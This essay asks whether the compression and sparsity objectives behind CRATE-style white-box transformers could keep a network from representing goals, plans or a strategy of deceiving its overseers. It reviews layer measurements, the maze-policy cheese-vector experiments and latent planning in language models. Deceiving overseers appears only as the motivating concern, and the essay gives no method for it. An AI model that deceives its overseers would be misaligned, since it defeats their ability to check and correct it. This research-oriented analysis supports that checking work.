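# Do compression and sparse-coding objectives limit what goals a network can represent?

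## How a network layer is built to compress and sparsify

In some neural networks, every layer is mathematically designed to compress the data passing through it and then rewrite the result with as few nonzero numbers as possible. The best-known is CRATE (Coding RATE transformer), which Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) presented in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* as a "white-box" version of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Designers of ordinary transformers developed the layers largely by experiment and have no comparable account of what each layer is for.

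Knowing that every layer compresses and simplifies its data might help rule out some of what a network can represent, such as certain goals, long plans, or a strategy of deceiving its overseers. Whether it does depends first on what the layers compute, and on how much of the network the compression objective determines and how much it leaves to training.

### Tokens, layers and training

A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in text and small patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. Three of CRATE's designers and Peng Wang wrote the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026), which calls the vectors that enter the stack token embeddings and the vectors that the layers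 produce token representations.

A network contains weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, and activations, which change with every input and include the token representations. A forward pass is a single run from input to output with the weights fixed. Training changes the weights to lower a training loss, which the people who train the network choose as a measure of how wrong its outputs are. For a language model, the loss is usually high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and an optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, repeating this over many examples.

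A standard transformer layer has two parts, attention followed by a multi-layer perceptron. Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of transformed vectors from the other tokens, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. The perceptron processes each token's vector separately. CRATE has the same two parts, and its designers derive both from one formula.

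### The formula behind the layer

Yu and colleagues give the fullest derivation in a longer paper from the same year, which has the same main title and the subtitle *Compression Is All There Is?* They want representations with four properties. The vectors should be compressed, lying close to low-dimensional regions. They should be linearised, so that those regions are flat, like lines or planes through the origin. They should be sparse, with the flat regions lined up along the coordinate axes so that most entries of each vector are zero. And they should be consistent, so that a decoder can recover the original data, at least approximately. The formula covers the first three properties and uses the following symbols.

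| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The token representations at one layer: d rows, and one column for each of the n tokens |
| Uₖ | A set of p perpendicular directions that span the k-th of K subspaces (the flat regions) |
| D | A dictionary: d directions, nearly perpendicular, from which a layer rebuilds each token |
| ε | The size of error that one tolerates when storing the vectors |
| α, β | Scaling factors, equal to d/(nε²) and p/(nε²) |
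| λ | The price of a nonzero entry |
| κ, η | Step sizes |

The basic quantity is the coding rate:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix and Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns exchanged. The product ZZᵀ is proportional to the covariance of the tokens, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The determinant, det, measures volume. With logarithms to base 2, the coding rate estimates the number of bits per token needed to store the vectors to precision ε, assuming they come from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud centred on zero. A cloud that extends in many directions has a larger volume, and so needs more bits, than one that lies close to a line.

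Real tokens rarely form a single cloud, so a second quantity measures the cost when one stores them subspace by subspace:

Rᶜ(Z | U) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + β(UₖᵀZ)(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ)

The matrix UₖᵀZ contains the coordinates of every token within subspace k. The formula for Rᶜ sums the coding rates of these coordinates over all the subspaces. The subspaces form a codebook, a fixed set of reference patterns used to encode the data. Because the full joint distribution of the tokens is unknown, Yu and colleagues treat Rᶜ as an upper bound on the true coding rate.

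The sparse rate reduction puts these together:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z | U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The last term penalizes each nonzero entry of Z by λ. To make computation easier, the designers usually replace the count of nonzero entries with ‖Z‖₁, the sum of the entries' absolute values. They need a term like this because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together leaves both coding rates unchanged, so the rates alone don't favor aligning the subspaces with the axes.

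On this account, a representation is good when the whole expression is large. Because Rᶜ is subtracted, the expression is larger when the tokens take few bits to store using the codebook. But R(Z) is added, so the expression is also larger when the tokens take many bits to store as a single cloud. "Compression" is therefore a loose description of the objective.

For example, suppose that tokens have two coordinates, the two axes serve as the subspaces, and the diagonal entries of αZZᵀ add up to 30. If all the tokens lie along the first axis, R is about 2.48 bits and Rᶜ is 2, so the score, R − Rᶜ, is 0.48. If half of them lie along each axis and each diagonal entry is 15, R rises to 4 and Rᶜ to about 3.09, for a score of 0.91. The second arrangement scores higher even though it takes more bits to store on either measure. Tokens that are all at zero take no bits to store, and their score is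 zero. A round cloud of tokens with the same ZZᵀ as the second arrangement also scores 0.91, because both rates depend on the tokens only through ZZᵀ. The sparsity penalty distinguishes the two, because tokens in the cloud that lie off the axes have two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

Yu and colleagues say that R(Z) promotes diversity and prevents collapse. They contrast their objective with neural collapse, a pattern in ordinary classifiers in which the representations of all examples of a class cluster around a single point. Because it includes R(Z), sparse rate reduction favours tokens that spread out inside their subspaces. This weakens the simplest version of the hope described above, that a compressing layer throws away as much as it can.

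### From a formula to a layer

Finding the representations that maximise this expression directly is too hard. The usual approach is to start with a guess and improve it in small steps, and unrolled optimisation turns each step into a layer of a network. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about large language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe this as treating a network's layers as successive steps of an algorithm that minimises some underlying objective. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun had applied the idea to sparse coding in 2010.

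CRATE builds directly on ReduNet, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022. Each ReduNet layer takes one gradient ascent step on the rate reduction, R minus Rᶜ, with no sparsity term. Its Rᶜ also differs slightly from CRATE's because it uses labels that assign each example to exactly one group. CRATE doesn't use these labels, and its tokens can have components in several subspaces.

ReduNet is also unusual in that its designers calculate each layer's parameters directly from the data, moving forward through the network, without backpropagation. Buchanan and colleagues explain that this proved impractical because the matrices take a lot of computation and the resulting steps may be so ineffective that the network needs thousands of layers. ReduNet is further limited by needing one class label per image, since many images contain several objects. In CRATE, each layer is still an optimisation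 step, but the step is split in two and the parameters are learned through training. The first half of the layer lowers Rᶜ, and the second half lowers the rest of the objective, which is the sparsity penalty minus R(Z).

### The attention step

To lower Rᶜ, one computes its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the tokens a short way in the opposite direction. The exact gradient is:

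∇Rᶜ = β Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ)(I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))⁻¹

The exponent at the end requires inverting a matrix for every subspace, at every layer, on every input. The derivation avoids this computation with three simplifications.

The first replaces the inverse of I + A with I − A, the opening terms of an infinite series. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this makes sense only when the token vectors are small, and the actual network includes a normalisation step to keep them small. The remaining gradient contains the product (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ), a table of similarities between every pair of tokens, measured inside subspace k.

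The second simplification passes that table through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one. Yu and colleagues justify this on the ground that a token should be compressed only together with tokens from its own subspace, and the weights serve as a soft estimate of which tokens those are. The textbook adds a practical reason: the raw similarities can grow without limit as the input gets longer, and the true gradient does not. The third simplification assumes that the subspaces between them cover the whole space. The result is an operation for each subspace, a sum over subspaces, and an update:

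SSA(Z | Uₖ) = (UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

MSSA(Z | U) = β Σₖ Uₖ SSA(Z | Uₖ)

Z′ = (1 − βκ)Z + βκ MSSA(Z | U)

Subspace self-attention (SSA) has a multi-head form (MSSA) in which each subspace corresponds to one attention head. A head projects all the tokens into its subspace, compares them there, and replaces each projection with a weighted average of the projections that resemble it. The network then maps the averages back into the full space and blends them with the old vectors. This moves similar tokens closer together, so they take fewer bits to encode with the codebook.

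This is nearly the same as attention in an ordinary transformer. The main difference is that a standard head has separate learned matrices for a token's query, the keys it is matched against, and the values that the head averages. CRATE uses Uₖᵀ for all three.

The original paper also derives a similar operation from denoising. Suppose a single token comes from one of the subspaces and random noise has pushed it off. Under some technical assumptions, the best estimate of the clean token combines the noisy token's projections onto all the subspaces, with most weight on the subspace that captures most of its length. Compressing against the subspaces is therefore close to denoising against them. Whatever falls outside the subspaces is treated as noise, though some of it would count as signal if the subspaces were chosen differently.

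The network that Yu and colleagues trained departs from the derivation in two places. They replaced the factor β[U₁, …, U_K], which maps the heads' outputs back into the full space, with a free matrix W learned in training, because this made training much faster. They also dropped the weights on the two parts of the update, leaving Z′ = Z + MSSA(Z). With W free, the architecture does not guarantee that the step points down the gradient of Rᶜ, so whether it does has to be measured in a trained network.

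### The sparse-coding step

The second half of the layer should make the tokens sparser while keeping R(Z) high. The gradient of R(Z) contains another inverse that takes a lot of compute, so the derivation takes a larger shortcut here. It introduces the dictionary D and looks for a sparse code Z″ such that DZ″ reproduces the compressed tokens Z′. Because the directions in D are nearly perpendicular, multiplying by D is close to a rotation, and rotations don't change the coding rate, so R(Z″) is approximately equal to R(Z′).

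In this derivation, then, the sparse-coding step preserves whatever spread the tokens still have after attention, and does not try to increase it. (An appendix to the longer paper reaches a similar operation by approximating R(Z) directly.) With the coding rate out of the way, the remaining problem is a standard one in statistics:

Z″ ≈ the Z ≥ 0 that minimises λ‖Z‖₁ + ½‖Z′ − DZ‖²

The first term is the charge for large or numerous entries. The second is the squared error in reproducing Z′. The ban on negative entries allows a simple reading of the code, in which each entry states how much of one dictionary direction the token contains. A well-known method for such problems is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, which would normally run for many rounds. A CRATE layer performs one:

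Z″ = ReLU(Z′ + ηDᵀ(Z′ − DZ′) − ηλ)

The calculation starts with Z′ as a first guess at the code. It computes the difference between DZ′ and Z′, corrects the guess in proportion to that difference, and subtracts the fixed amount ηλ from every entry. ReLU then sets all negative entries to zero. In the simplest case, where D is the identity matrix and ηλ is 0.1, a token with entries 0.9, 0.05 and −0.3 becomes 0.8, 0 and 0.

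The step therefore discards weak and negative entries. Which features of the input become weak entries depends on D, since a pattern that spreads thinly over one set of directions can be a single strong entry in another. An ordinary transformer has a multi-layer perceptron at this point in the layer.

### Where the codebook comes from

The derivation takes the subspaces U and the dictionary D as given, but in the network they are weights learned in training. Together they make up the layer's codebook. Each layer has its own codebook because each layer changes the distribution of tokens that the next one receives.

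Yu and colleagues therefore separate two processes. In the forward pass, which they call optimisation, each layer shifts the tokens towards a higher sparse rate reduction, given a fixed codebook. In the backward pass, which they call learning, backpropagation adjusts the codebook (U and D) so that the network's outputs fit the training data better.

The two processes have different objectives. Sparse rate reduction is the layer objective, the quantity that one layer's forward step should improve. The image classifiers in the original paper add a special token to each image and apply a linear function to that token's final representation to predict the label. Their training loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. This loss contains no coding rate and no count of nonzero entries. In the longer paper, CRATE models are also trained on other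 tasks, including filling in hidden parts of images, filling in hidden words, and predicting the next word of a text.

CRATE's designers used sparse rate reduction to decide what form a layer should have before they trained the network. Training then optimised how well the network classified images or predicted words. Descriptions of CRATE as a network that "optimises sparse rate reduction" can wrongly suggest that training selected for the most compact representations.

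In ReduNet, the same objective fixed both the form of each layer and its parameters. CRATE instead learns the parameters from a training loss, which made the approach workable on large datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a CRATE model with about 23 million parameters reached 70.8 per cent accuracy in the original paper, against 72.4 per cent for a conventional vision transformer of similar size. These are small networks, and Yu and colleagues say that they could not test at industrial scale. Because the parameters are learned from the training loss, the compression objective no longer determines what the subspaces are. The layer formula specifies that the tokens should end up near some set of subspaces and have sparse codes in some dictionary, but it doesn't specify what any of those directions represents.

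Yu and colleagues regard this division of labour as a strength. They claim the representations have "a certain agnosticism" towards the task and the loss because, in their view, many different tasks will fit the codebooks well enough for the forward pass to produce compact and sparse representations. This claim concerns the form of the representations and does not imply that networks trained with different losses will learn the same features. There is little reason to expect that they would, because backpropagation fits each codebook to a particular relation between inputs and outputs.

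The 2026 textbook keeps the objective, the two steps and the separation of forward from backward almost unchanged. It is more explicit about the assumptions behind the attention step and adds a version of CRATE for sequences such as text. It also suggests an interpretation of the codebook in which the directions in a subspace may correspond to aspects of a token's meaning. If so, that meaning comes from the training data and loss. A CRATE model that classifies photographs and one that predicts the next word have essentially the same layer formula, but they learn different weights, including different codebooks.

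## Whether trained layers actually compress

Any argument from "each layer compresses" to a conclusion about goals requires that layers in trained networks actually compress. CRATE's derivation cannot settle whether they do, because it assumes that the codebook fits the incoming tokens and that its approximations hold, whereas training adjusts the codebook to lower the training loss. Two research groups have measured what the layers do, and their results partly conflict.

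### What CRATE's designers measured

Yu and colleagues measured two quantities at every layer of their trained image classifiers. After the attention step, they computed Rᶜ, the amount of storage needed to encode the tokens subspace by subspace, using that layer's own learned subspaces. After the sparse-coding step, they computed the share of nonzero entries. They averaged both quantities over 1,000 ImageNet images.

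In CRATE-Small, a model with about 13 million parameters, both quantities usually fell from layer to layer, but the share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer. Yu and colleagues attribute this rise to the linear classifier that follows, which needs to mix features. Other model sizes gave similar curves, and models with more layers did better. In CRATE-Base, which has about 23 million parameters, the untrained network did little to reduce either quantity, and the reduction across layers became much clearer as training went on. The learned subspaces were close to perpendicular, as the derivation assumes, and more so in later layers.

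These results favour the premise, but they don't show that any particular attention step compresses. Each layer has its own subspaces, so both the tokens and the measure change from one layer to the next. A lower Rᶜ at layer six than at layer five could mean that the tokens have become more compact, or that layer six's subspaces capture less of them. Rᶜ also depends on the scale of U, which in the published code is an ordinary weight matrix whose columns aren't kept at length one during training. Halving every entry of U would lower Rᶜ without moving the tokens. The curves also leave out R(Z), the part of the objective that rewards spread, so they don't show whether the sparse rate reduction as a whole improved.

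The sparsity result is easier to interpret because counting zeros requires no codebook. But the penalty λ may cause few of those zeros. The code sets both λ and the step size η to 0.1 by default, so the penalty subtracts only 0.01 from each entry. Normalisation just before this step scales typical entries to a size of around 1, at least early in training, so most of the zeros probably come from the ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero.

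### Testing the attention step alone

A direct test measures Rᶜ before and after one attention step, using the same subspaces both times. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) did this in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, with a deliberately simple stack of 12 untrained attention steps and no sparse coding between them. The input was 196 random Gaussian tokens of dimension 384, and each layer had six random 64-dimensional subspaces.

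In this setting, the attention step was meant to compress the tokens but expanded them. Rᶜ went up at every layer and generally kept climbing through the stack. When Hu and colleagues replaced the attention step with a step along the exact gradient, Rᶜ went down.

They trace the problem to the approximation that avoids the matrix inverse. This approximation leaves two terms in the gradient. The first-order term pulls the tokens towards zero, and the second-order term pushes them outwards to correct for the first term pulling too hard. The update that Hu and colleagues tested keeps only the second-order term, without the pull it is meant to correct.

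The smallest possible case shows the effect. Take a single token and a single direction, and let z be the token's size along that direction. Then Rᶜ is ½ log(1 + βz²), and its exact gradient is βz/(1 + βz²). The two-term approximation to the gradient is βz − β²z³. With β = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the token moves as follows:

| Starting size | Exact gradient | Both terms | First-order term only | Second-order term only |
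|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

For a token of size 1, the exact step lowers Rᶜ from 0.5 bits to about 0.32. The two-term step leaves it at 0.5, because the two terms cancel. Without the first-order term, Rᶜ rises to about 0.85 bits. This last version, shown in the last column, moves the token outwards from every starting size, so no choice of scale would make it lower Rᶜ.

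In the two-term column, by contrast, the step is almost exact for a small token, has no effect at size 1, and fails badly at size 2. This helps explain why Rᶜ still rose when Hu and colleagues kept both terms in their 12-layer test. The missing first-order term therefore cannot be the whole cause, and the scale of the tokens probably matters as well. If the entries of the random tokens have variance 1, a standard result about random matrices puts the values of βz² along the main directions of each subspace between roughly 36 and 484. The two-term step compresses only where that value is below 1. For tokens of length one, which CRATE's derivation assumes, the same calculation gives values from about 0.1 to 1.3, so the approximation would point the right way in most directions.

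### The derived update and the layer that runs

The update that Yu and colleagues derive differs slightly from the one that Hu and colleagues tested. The derived update weights the old tokens by 1 − βκ and the attention output by βκ. The factor 1 − βκ, which shrinks the old tokens, is what remains of the first-order term. The implemented layer drops both weights.

Two tokens in one direction, at 1 and −1, show how much the factor matters. Again let β be 1 and the step size 0.5. Each token is more similar to itself than to the other, and the softmax gives it weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted average for the first token is therefore about 0.76. The derived update moves this token from 1 to 0.88, and by symmetry the other moves to −0.88, so Rᶜ falls. The implemented form, if its output matrix still matches the subspaces, moves them to 1.76 and −1.76, and Rᶜ rises. (With only one token,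 the derived update changes nothing, because the average of a single token is the token itself.)

The toy experiment therefore counts more against the layer as built than against the derived formula. But Yu and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation and do not prove that it always lowers Rᶜ. They write that they made the simplest choices available and do not claim the network is optimally designed.

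The effect also depends on the free output matrix W. In the two-token case, a W of −0.5 would move the first token to about 0.62 and compress the pair, while a W of 1 would expand it. Normalisation also matters. In the published code, each layer rescales the tokens before adding the attention output to them, so expansion in one layer can't simply accumulate in the next.

Hu and colleagues trained several versions of the layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to find out how much the output matrix matters.

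| Version | What the layer does with the attention output | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Maps it back through the subspaces and adds it | 76.87 |
| CRATE-N | Maps it back through the subspaces and subtracts it | 81.52 |
| CRATE-T | Uses the transpose of the subspace matrix | 85.49 |
| CRATE-Fix | Uses a fixed random matrix | 80.73 |
| CRATE-Identity | Adds it with no output matrix | 83.18 |
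| CRATE | Uses the free learned matrix W | 86.67 |

Across these variants, accuracy doesn't track how faithfully the attention step compresses. CRATE-N subtracts the attention output, which pulls the tokens inwards and so follows the objective more faithfully than CRATE-C does. It is also almost five points more accurate than CRATE-C, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the objective is useful. But a fixed random matrix, which has no basis in the derivation, comes within a point of CRATE-N, and the transpose and the identity both beat it. The best version has about 5.7 million parameters, against 3.9 million for the others, which may account for some of its lead.

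### What training does to the whole objective

A layer whose attention step expands the tokens might still improve the objective overall, because the sparse-coding step follows. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the full expression, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, at each layer of 12-layer models. This is the sparse rate reduction with its sign reversed, so lower is better. They trained four of the versions (CRATE, CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and repeated the measurement during training.

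At random initialisation, the measure fell almost steadily over about the first nine layers and then rose over the rest. This happened in all four versions, including CRATE-C, whose attention step expands the tokens in the toy test, and CRATE-N, whose attention step is designed to do the opposite. The improvement therefore can't be evidence that attention compresses as intended. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU in the sparse-coding step may cause much of the improvement, but leave the question to later research.

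As training proceeded, the measure got worse at every layer, with rare exceptions in the last few layers of CRATE-C. This compares each layer with itself earlier in training, so a trained network could still improve the objective from one layer to the next over part of its depth. But its representations score worse on the objective than those of the same network before training.

Hu and colleagues conjecture that the untrained network compresses too much. On this account, the first few layers quickly bring the tokens close to a local optimum of the objective and may discard useful information in the process. Training then undoes some of the compression to recover what the task needs. The curves fit this explanation but do not establish it, because Hu and colleagues did not measure how much task-relevant information each layer lost or regained. The measure could also rise for other reasons.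 With λ set to 0.1, a token with half of its 384 entries nonzero adds about 19 to the measure through the sparsity penalty alone. A loss of sparsity could therefore raise the measure with no change in either coding rate. Growth in the learned matrix U could also raise it by increasing Rᶜ.

Yu and colleagues found that training helped the layers reduce Rᶜ and increase sparsity, while Hu and colleagues found that training made the combined objective worse. These results don't necessarily conflict. Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and sparsity separately across the depth of ImageNet models, whereas Hu and colleagues measured the combined objective, which includes R(Z), in smaller models on much smaller images. A network could learn to reduce Rᶜ more steadily from layer to layer while the combined objective rose at every layer. Their results for untrained networks are harder to reconcile, since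 one group saw little improvement across the layers and the other saw a clear improvement. Differences in measures, models and data may explain this, but a firm answer would require both sets of measurements on the same trained network.

### Evidence that the objective still matters

Hu and colleagues also report results that support the objective. They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) and layer version. They averaged the measure over each model's layers and computed the model's generalisation gap, which is its loss on unseen images minus its loss on the training images. They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the model with the higher measure has the larger gap in every pair of models and −1 if it always has the smaller gap.

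For models of width 384, sparse rate reduction had a correlation of 0.445, the highest of more than twenty measures Hu and colleagues compared. The next best measure, at 0.415, was based on how confidently a model separates the classes. Sparse rate reduction also came first for models of width 768, at 0.407. A correlation of 0.445 means that the two rankings agree on about 72 per cent of pairs of models, if there are no ties. Hu and colleagues describe their result as bearing on a causal relationship, but a rank correlation cannot show that better compression causes the smaller gap, since a difference in design could produce both.

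Their other experiment comes closer to a causal test. They added the measure to the training loss as a regulariser, an extra term that penalises a network for a poor score on the objective. Applying this term to the last layer raised the accuracy of all four versions on both datasets. CRATE-C gained the most, rising from 43.40 to 44.53 per cent on CIFAR-100. CRATE itself rose from 86.67 to 86.79 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is 12 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. Applying the regulariser to a randomly chosen layer at each step made all four versions less accurate on CIFAR-10.

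A model can therefore perform well under some pressure towards the objective, and that pressure may help slightly. Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions about generalisation to CRATE and its relatives, partly because the measure is not properly defined for a standard transformer, which has separate matrices for queries, keys and values. They also note that all their models are small.

### Making layers descend

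The gap between a layer's design and its trained behaviour extends beyond CRATE. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, point out that transformers derived from optimisation steps do not steadily optimise their objective once trained, for two reasons. The learned weights are not guaranteed to satisfy the conditions under which each layer lowers its objective. Training also places one optimisation problem inside another, which the layers' design does not take into account.

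Their remedy is to require descent during training. The expected loss computed from each layer's output must be no more than a set fraction of the loss computed from the previous layer's output. If that fraction is 0.9, each layer has to cut the loss by at least a tenth. The training procedure gives each constraint a multiplier that sets how heavily violations are penalized. The multiplier rises while the layer violates its constraint and falls when the loss is below the limit. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss plus all the penalties.

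The method also works on conventional transformers. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues used it to train a 24-layer version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews. With ordinary training, the loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at layer 19. With the constraints, it fell much more smoothly, and the model kept more of its accuracy when they added noise to its inputs. The ordinary model's uneven curve is expected because standard training scores only the final output, so earlier layers aren't trained to produce good answers of their own.

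In their theory, each layer's constraint holds up to a small tolerance with a certain probability, so the chance that all of them hold shrinks as layers are added. If each held with probability 0.95 independently, all 24 would hold only about 29 per cent of the time. A second theorem shows that, even so, the best layer so far approaches a near-optimal loss as the network gets deeper.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues require the task loss to fall across layers, but they do not constrain the coding rate or sparsity. A network trained this way makes steadily better predictions from layer to layer, while its representations might become more or less compact. One could try writing similar constraints for the sparse rate reduction, and the regulariser of Hu and colleagues is a weaker form of this idea.

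CRATE-N addresses the criticism by changing the sign of the attention step so that the design itself pulls tokens inwards. It still learns its subspaces from the training loss, and its combined objective worsened during training, as it did in the other versions. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues still interpret the layers of modern networks as steps that "iteratively achieve better compression". This interpretation is compatible with the measurements of Hu and colleagues as an account of where a layer's form comes from, but applying it to a particular trained network requires measuring that network.

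### What an argument about goals may assume

Measurements of trained CRATE image classifiers with up to a few tens of millions of parameters show that tokens tend to become sparser with depth and take fewer bits to encode using each layer's own subspaces. The measurements do not support the claims that every attention step compresses or that training drives the representations towards the most compact form available. Both groups took their layer-by-layer measurements mainly or entirely on image classifiers, so extending even these trends to language models, where questions about plans and deception are more pressing, is an extrapolation.

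Someone who claims that compression keeps a certain goal out of a network has to show that the network does compress, by measuring each step against fixed subspaces and at a fixed scale. Someone who doubts the claim can simply assume that every layer lowers Rᶜ exactly as designed. If that idealised network could still represent the goal, the designed compression gives no reason to think the goal is absent from a real network that compresses less reliably.

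## What it means for a network to represent a goal, a plan or a deceptive strategy

Whether a perfectly compressing network could still represent a particular goal depends on what "represent" means. People who say a network has a goal may mean that it encodes what a character in a story wants, that something in its activations steers its output towards a target, or only that it keeps reaching the same result. A limit on what activations can hold could affect some of these without affecting others.

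### Represented goals and pursued goals

A network represents a goal if an observer can read the goal from its activations, whether the goal is the network's own or someone else's. A network pursues a goal if its behaviour is organised to bring about that outcome, whether or not its activations represent it. All behaviour has some outcome, so pursued outcomes need a test to distinguish them from the rest. An outcome counts as pursued if, over a range of obstacles, the network changes its behaviour and still brings the outcome about. This sense of "goal" implies neither desire nor awareness.

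Suppose a tiny network controls a heater. It receives the room's temperature t and sets the heating to ReLU(20 − t), so it heats only when the room is below 20 degrees. If an open window cools the room, the heating rises and brings the temperature back towards 20, so the network pursues 20 degrees as a goal. The number 20 is a weight and stays the same on every input. The activations hold only the temperature and the shortfall, which is 3 when the room is at 17.

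Another controller also receives a requested temperature s and computes ReLU(s − t), so its target is an activation. Overwriting s with 25 during a forward pass changes the heating just as a request for 25 degrees would. Getting the same effect in the fixed controller requires editing a weight.

The fixed controller's activations cannot carry information about its target, because in information theory a quantity that never varies has zero entropy. Below 20 degrees, adding the temperature to the shortfall gives 20 every time, but so does a rule that ignores the activations and always answers 20. Researchers often look for goals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. A probe needs examples in which the property differs, so it cannot learn to detect a goal that stays the same on every input, though editing the network might still expose that goal.

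A system may also pursue a goal that no single part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1970s essay *A Cure for the Common Code?* describes a designer of chess programs who remarked that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description of what the program "wanted" was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them amounted to "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from its other computations working together. Dennett used the case to argue against the view that a system believes something only if it contains an explicit statement of it.

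The obstacle test determines whether the program pursues the early queen as a goal. If an opponent blocks the queen's usual diagonal and the program clears another path for it, the program's play is organised around getting the queen out. Alternatively, the program may just favour moves that let its pieces attack more squares, and the queen comes out as a side effect. In that case, the designer's description will fail as soon as some other move attacks more squares.

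| Case | Example | Can one read the goal from the activations? | Does the network pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent's goal | A language model processes a story about a traveller who wants to reach Rome | Yes | No |
| A goal that steers the network's own output | The heater controller with a requested temperature | Yes | Yes |
| A goal that no activation represents | A network that behaves like Dennett's chess program | No | Yes, if it passes the obstacle test |
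| A fixed goal in the weights | The heater controller built for 20 degrees | No, only the situation | Yes |

The last two cases have no sharp boundary, since a tendency that seems to be spread across the whole network may turn out, after enough analysis, to depend on a few weights. Both have the same consequence for arguments from compression, because CRATE's coding rates and sparsity penalty are functions of Z, the token representations. A goal that exists only in the weights changes Z only through its effects, such as the shortfall in the heater.

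### A target that one can see and move

In the best-known attempt to find a goal inside a trained network, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze affects which one it follows.

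The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels visually and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations from a different maze. The most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

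They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. They measured the success of these edits by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to each target square. In small mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 across all target squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to target by any method.

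These interventions show that the network represents the cheese's location and uses it to choose its moves, but not that the channels represent the cheese *as a goal*. A network that avoids cheese could use the same representation. The tendency to approach the cheese probably lies in the later weights that process these channels.

Two other results fit this interpretation. The edited network sometimes bypassed the marked square, just as the original network sometimes bypassed the cheese. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the network seek cheese much less, often as though the maze contained none, while adding it did not change how often the network sought cheese. In terms of the heater example, the maze network has a changeable target in its activations and what appears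 to be a fixed tendency to approach it in its weights.

The pull towards the corner is harder to locate. Mini and colleagues built a similar vector for it from mazes whose reachable top-right point was higher or lower. Adding that vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. A standing pull in the weights towards the top right, where the cheese always was in training, would explain this result, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation against others.

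### When a future step counts as a plan

A goal is an outcome, and a plan concerns the steps toward it. Here, a network represents a plan when an activation represents something the network will do later, and changing that activation changes what the network does before then.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning in language models more strictly. A representation of a future word or concept must cause the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning) and to produce preceding words that make it fit (backward planning). A representation can change the present output without making the future word fit better, so a network may have a plan in the looser sense and fail the stricter test.

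Both definitions exclude cases in which the future is merely predictable. A probe could read many future outputs from a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also discuss the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But predicting the word in between, "is", doesn't require knowing the capital's name.

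Their simplest positive case is the choice between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose the article before it produces "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of open language models, the 14-billion-parameter version produced "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest versions always produced "a".

To find the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, separate networks that rewrite part of a model's computation as a sparse list of features. When a model chose correctly, features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct.

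This satisfies both definitions, though the plan reaches only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also observe that the features represent the planned word and are not specific to planning. A feature for "accountant" may be active because the text mentions an accountant or because the model is about to name one. To tell which, one has to find out how the rest of the network uses the feature, because its content is the same in both cases. Similarly, a representation of the cheese's location is not enough to tell whether the network will go there.

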